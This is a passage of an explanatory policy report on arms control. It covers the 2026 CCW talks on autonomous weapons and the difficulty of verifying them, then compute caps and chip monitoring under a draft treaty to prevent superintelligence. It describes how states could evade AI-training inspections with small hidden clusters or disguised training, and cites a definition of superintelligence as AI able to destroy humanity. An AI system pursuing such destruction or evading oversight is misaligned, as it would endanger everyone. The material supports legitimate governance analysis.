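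- States would never develop or use autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words come from the landmine ban.
- States would use the remaining autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers is a military objective only while it does so, and a machine may strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

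The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people partly because a machine would have to recognise and spare the wounded and those trying to surrender. It also expects that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft on 3 September 2026. Neither addition was among the main changes he listed, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling, because some delegations refused to accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Without that paragraph, the text mainly covers how armies use the weapons, which is harder to check than what they build and keep in peacetime.

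The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The November conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol.

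The CCW decides by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block the protocol. Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, followed the bargaining and describes it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He reports that a clear majority first backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but by Friday night was offering "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

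The conference therefore gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The mandate no longer mentions either of the two tiers. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, nevertheless called the result a significant step forward (press release quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

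The opponents gave different reasons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. In March its delegates had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the words on control in the group's report created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

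According to Al-Monitor (2026), the United States and Russia both hold that existing laws suffice. This is a fair criticism of the draft's first tier, which mostly repeats those laws, though the opponents helped to shape it that way. The argument is weaker against the ICRC's additions, because no general treaty now forbids an army to use machines that find and kill enemy soldiers by themselves, provided the machines spare everyone the law protects.

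In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that governments have become stuck on whether to have a treaty at all, and that this is a false choice. The record on other weapons gives him some support. The Pentagon cancelled its blinding laser under a policy that bound nobody else, while the binding 1996 rules on mines barely restrained Russia in Ukraine.

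Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions did this and got stronger treaties, but most of the main users of those weapons did not join. South Africa and South Korea, among others, warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

### A function or an object

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons was wrong to model itself on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, which were about particular kinds of weapon. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a boat or a tank, sometimes by changing only the software, and the object looks the same afterwards. Rosert and Sauer would therefore have states accept a general duty to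 keep humans in control of attacks, instead of banning a category of weapons. They also doubt that campaigners should rely on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because machines may learn to. They prefer the argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity.

The contrast between functions and objects is a little too simple, because the landmine ban also depends on a function. It allows or forbids the same MON-50 mine according to what sets it off. That rule works tolerably well because anyone can photograph a tripwire. Autonomy is harder to verify because it leaves so little evidence.

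Other advocates want a narrower prohibition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for banning autonomous weapons that target people. His main concern is scale, because a handful of people could launch 10,000 drones that find their own victims, whereas 10,000 piloted drones would need a great many pilots. This ban would not cover the guns that defend ships or the submarines that hunt other submarines. It would also give negotiators a category that the public can understand, as "anti-personnel mine" did.

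A duty of human control applies to every weapon, but only the attacker knows whether that duty was met. A ban on a class of weapons is easier for outsiders to check, as long as they can recognise which weapons belong to it.

### Could the enemy tell?

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, against retreating fighters, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone attacks only when an operator presses the button. The panel did not establish whether any drone had chosen a target by itself.

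Laboratories can identify sarin in a soil sample, and the ban on gas applies no matter who chose the target or how. A pressure mine is almost as informative, because its mechanism shows that the victim set it off, though its age may be disputed. A rule on autonomy covers how a person or machine made a decision, and the crater and wreckage are the same whether a pilot or software picked the target.

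The parts of a captured drone offer some clues about whether a person chose its target. A drone with no radio receiver or control cable had no pilot when it struck, but an operator may have picked the target before launch, as happens with many guided missiles. A processor that can recognise targets is weak evidence that the drone chose its own, because many drones in Ukraine fly the last stretch by themselves towards a target the pilot has already selected. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, which is one reason armies want autonomy.

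Finding a recognition chip in a drone is weak evidence that software chose its target. Suppose the defenders believe that software chose the target in one strike out of five. Suppose also that all of those drones carry the chip, as do half of the drones whose targets a human chose. Finding the chip then raises the probability that software chose the target from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. Few governments would retaliate or publicly accuse an enemy on that basis.

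The number of strikes is not much better evidence. A hundred operators who each choose a target every minute could order 1,000 strikes in ten minutes, and the defenders do not know how many operators the enemy has. Or one officer may have approved a list of 1,000 targets the night before.

The same problem affects each of the draft's limits. The defenders cannot see the area, duration or number of attacks that the enemy programmed into a drone, just as they cannot count the shells behind a field of unexploded bomblets. They also cannot judge whether the attacker could anticipate a weapon's effects, because that depends on test results that the attacker holds. When a drone hits an ambulance, the cause may be an unpredictable weapon, careless use of a predictable one, or a human pilot's mistake.

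Attackers could keep proof that they complied. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states record the video and the human command for each attack, and seal the record with a digital code that would expose later tampering. If someone challenged an attack, the state could open that one record to inspectors. This would help a government show its innocence, and courts could use the records after a war. But it would require inspectors whom both sides trust, and a state could choose not to record the attacks it wants to hide.

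### Lines drawn on visible features

The type of target is easier to see than the decision behind the attack. Defenders know whether a drone hit a tank, a bus or a man walking across a field. But the ICRC's two proposed rules would apply only to autonomous weapons, and piloted drones may lawfully attack individual soldiers or a bus full of troops. The killing of a soldier in the open therefore does not prove a violation unless someone shows that no human was guiding the drone.

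Access to the software might not settle the matter either, because a program that recognises people in order to avoid them could, with a small change, be used to aim at them. To prove a breach, an inspector might need the exact version that was running during the attack.

A prohibition on weapons that target people would be easier to enforce before the fighting starts, if it covered development, as the ICRC wants. Manufacturers have to advertise, and armies have to test weapons and train with them. A sales leaflet promising that a drone would hunt infantry on its own would be good evidence, as Norinco's leaflet was for its laser. A state that made the weapon in secret for its own army would leave fewer traces.

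Size and payload are the easiest features to check. A treaty could set a minimum weight for autonomous weapons, so that armies could keep large anti-ship missiles but not swarms of small drones carrying a few grams of explosive. The weight test in the cluster munitions treaty is similar. But if the minimum applied only to autonomous weapons, inspectors would still have to prove that a small drone was autonomous. An army could make its autonomous drones look remotely controlled by fitting them with radio receivers that it never used.

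Defenders could tell whether a drone was banned just by weighing it if the rule covered all small armed drones, piloted or not, as Lamberth and Scharre suggest. Of the lines considered here, this one is closest to "no gas", because a single find would prove a breach. It would also require armies to give up the most. Russia and Ukraine both depend on small piloted drones every day, and states have seldom given up a weapon they relied on so heavily.

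## Frontier AI: compute thresholds and outright prohibition

Unlike a drone, an AI model cannot be weighed, and even its developers cannot tell exactly what it will be able to do until they have built it. People who want to limit the most capable models have therefore mostly proposed rules about the computing used to build them. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers step by step. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 (three trillion trillion) operations.

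### Four kinds of rule

The broadest proposal is to ban *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of mental task. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for this ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. A narrower rule would ban any training run above a fixed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that combines the two. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone.

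Their draft also creates a band below the cap where developers may train models under supervision. Daley examines a milder arrangement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. Such a deal could suit two governments that fear surprise more than they hope for a decisive lead. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

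Disclosure duties are the weakest of the four. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may train a model of any size. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also made developers report large training runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

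Opponents of binding limits mostly argue that a country that restrains its companies will fall behind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that senior legislators from both American parties opposed prominent safety proposals, warning about "ceding ground to China". Chinese officials retreated from stricter rules amid talk that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. Disclosure requirements also had opponents in Washington, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that imposed them.

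As of December 2026, no treaty limited how large a model anyone could train. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but that agreement covers one use of AI and does not limit its capabilities.

### A prohibition made of numbers

Parties to the draft treaty promise not to build superintelligence, which the text defines as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could apply that definition to a half-finished model. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only that someone exceeded a numerical limit.

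| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training in the supervised band | Above 10^22 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
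| Holding AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half capacity, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a lawful private cluster could therefore enter the supervised band undetected, but could hardly reach the prohibited one.

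The cap is lower than the amount of compute leading developers already use. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. People could keep using those models but could not train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog (Scher 2025).

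Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared sites, though the owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The rule would work much like the tags that Fetter and Garwin proposed for missiles. A cluster of 1,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse would be a breach whatever the chips were doing. Verification would be harder inside a declared site, because inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. If they could not tell which was happening, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

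For suspected violations, the draft treaty borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host must open the site within 24 hours, much sooner than under the convention, and each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. No state can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

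The draft also allows exceptions, since its technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine, subject to a veto by either government. This is tighter than the exception for tear gas because each activity needs permission, but every permitted run would make a forbidden one harder to recognise.

### Why not simply ban dangerous AI?

A ban on "AI that could cause human extinction" would state the aim more directly than a compute cap does, but lawyers object that nobody could apply it in time. If the ban is defined by outcome, the clearest proof that a model is prohibited would be the catastrophe itself, after which no court could enforce the ban. Criminal law can tolerate vague boundaries, such as the one between murder and manslaughter, because society survives a wrong verdict. A vague AI ban would also make it easier for company lawyers to find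 ways around it, much as multinationals can avoid most of their tax without breaking any rule. If the penalty were only a fine, a company might treat it as a business cost.

The usual legal answer is to prohibit an earlier, measurable step. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium, so they do not have to judge whether a government wants a bomb. The draft treaty takes the same approach with compute, so the lawyers' objection applies to its definition but much less to its operative rules.

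A numerical threshold also helps rival governments coordinate, because they can agree on whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations even if they disagree about which models are dangerous. The choice of 10^24 is arbitrary, as were the proposals of three and seven inspections a year in the 1963 test-ban talks. "Stop where we are now" is a more natural point to agree on, but it would leave the United States ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a figure that puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

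A precise rule can still restrict the wrong thing. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named particular rifles and listed features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without those features. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI model can do, and they use compute only as a proxy for that.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. Scher estimates that roughly three factories make the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record what leaves each one.

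Chips that buyers already own are harder to find. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

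Small hidden sites can break the cap quickly. If 16 chips take two years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations, 100 chips take about four months and 1,000 chips about 12 days. A violator would gain little at first, since better models already exist. A run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the cap, would take 1,000 chips about 32 years. It would take 100,000 chips about four months, but a site of that size is easy to spot. The cap therefore protects best while a dangerous model still needs far more compute than the cap allows.

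Inspectors also have to check what the declared chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These human methods could start almost at once, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. The technical methods could give stronger evidence, but until researchers solve several hard problems, a determined state could get around them.

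Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, are the least mature. By one estimate he cites, such meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Existing software can recognise AI training in a cooperative data centre with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

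A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Running a finished model requires little traffic between groups, while training a large one requires a lot. Inspectors can check cables more easily than programs. The method would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, and the draft treaty prohibits research into ways of doing that outside monitored sites.

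### How a fixed cap wears out

Compute indicates a model's abilities only for a given state of the art. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If this continued under a treaty with a fixed cap of 10^24 operations, the models it allowed would become steadily more capable.

| Years after the treaty starts | What a run of 10^24 could achieve, in starting-year operations | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Private cluster limit needed, in H100s |
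|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

Suppose the parties want to stop a model that would take 10^26 operations to train when the treaty starts. The cap is 10^24, a hundred times lower. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, that model could be trained under the cap after about 4.2 years. By then, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval and would take sixteen unmonitored chips about a week, could produce a model that the treaty banned on its first day. If the parties tightened the limits to keep pace, within three years they would have to monitor computers less powerful than a single H100, and soon after that, home computers.

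Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would shorten the margin in this example from 4.2 years to about 2.4. Developers can also improve a model's answers without new training, by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now, not a permanent measure.

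This is why the draft treaty also restricts research. If a research ban slowed efficiency gains from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3 a year, the same margin would last about 17 years. How long the clear numerical limit stays effective therefore depends on a much vaguer rule against research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (superintelligence). Officials would have to decide which projects that rule covers.

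Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading companies, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, so governments could interview them and track their employment. But a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new algorithm. The plan also assumed, in August 2025, that existing models could do little to advance AI research. Models now do a growing share of that research, so inspectors would have to watch how people use old models as well as how they train new ones.

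The European threshold may rise instead. A European policy study that Ansari cites recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 because the compute used for leading models has been doubling about every six months. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to pick out the few most advanced models each year, but it has to fall if the aim is to keep a certain ability out of reach.

### Less time to respond

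The longer a treaty freezes models but lets countries keep buying chips, the less time the leading country also has to discover cheating and restart its own programme, even if algorithms do not improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their models, while their compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. If it cheats after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has more chips to use, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

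Gan then works out how much inspection would deter a cheat. In the main example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and cheating that the other side doesn't answer 3.2. A cheat caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32%. Inspection can therefore deter cheating even if a cheat would succeed two times out of three.

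To keep that chance at 32% with less time, inspectors must work faster, which costs more. Once the response time falls below 6.9 months, the inspections needed cost more than either country gains from the pause. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the agreement would not be worth starting at the original monitoring cost.

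Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The broader result, that cheating becomes quicker when chips accumulate during a pause, does not depend on those values. The draft treaty lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, which would slow or stop the accumulation.

### What monitoring gives away

Gan considers the resources that monitoring requires but not the secrets it might reveal, which are Daley's main concern. To check one training run, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. A series of harmless-looking reports, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might show when a laboratory will finish its next model.

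The AI tools that find a hidden training run can also extract secrets from compliance data, and a government has to consider what a rival may learn from stored data years later. It therefore hands over less. The rival is then less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access, which increases the government's fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement less likely.

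His remedy is to design monitoring systems that report whether a state kept the rule and as little else as possible, and to let the inspected state check what information left the site. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. The draft treaty does nearly the opposite for its two leading members, since the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Sensitive sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks, but any other country that joined would still open its data centres to the two strongest AI powers.

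A stricter ban might be easier to accept here, because a chip that is switched off reveals almost nothing about its owner's work, and inspectors need only confirm that it stays off. But the chip also can't do anything useful while it is off, which is why Scher and colleagues preferred to keep chips running under supervision.

### Frontier AI and the earlier cases

The military value of frontier AI resembles that of the weapons states have been least willing to ban, such as submarines and long-range missiles, and its commercial value is far greater. Scher notes that the market for CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals that states agreed to phase out in 1987, was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Annual sales and share values are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large. Scher argues that superintelligence would be no advantage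 if it killed its makers along with everyone else. Even a country that expected to win the race might therefore want a ban, but only if its leaders believed the danger was real. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task.

The same chips can serve hospitals, shops, spies and weapons designers, so AI is as dual-use as biology. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because a few chips cannot grow into thousands overnight as bacteria can. But a trained model is easy to copy. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the model has spread, their finding is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

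Central control would make a compute cap easier to obey. Very few organisations can train a leading model, and nobody reaches 10^24 operations by mistake, so accidental violations like those that undid the limits on submarines and bombing would be rare. But companies own most of the chips, so governments would have to police those companies, and a government could still choose to cheat.

The United States and China lead the field, so a first agreement would resemble the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, but it would soon need more parties. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting ban would have to include nearly every country that could obtain the necessary chips.

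The draft treaty is much harder to leave than the mine ban, which five states left on six months' notice. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after it left, other states could use sabotage or military force against it if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would prevent a country from joining, building up its chips and then leaving with them, but they might also deter countries from joining.

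Finke would allow withdrawal after four months, about as long as the fastest large data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. None of the eight arms and environmental agreements he surveyed set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He suggests a fixed period of restraint for AI, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The draft treaty has no end date, and either the United States or China could block any lasting change to the cap. One government could therefore keep the cap after the danger had passed, or refuse to lower it as algorithms improved.
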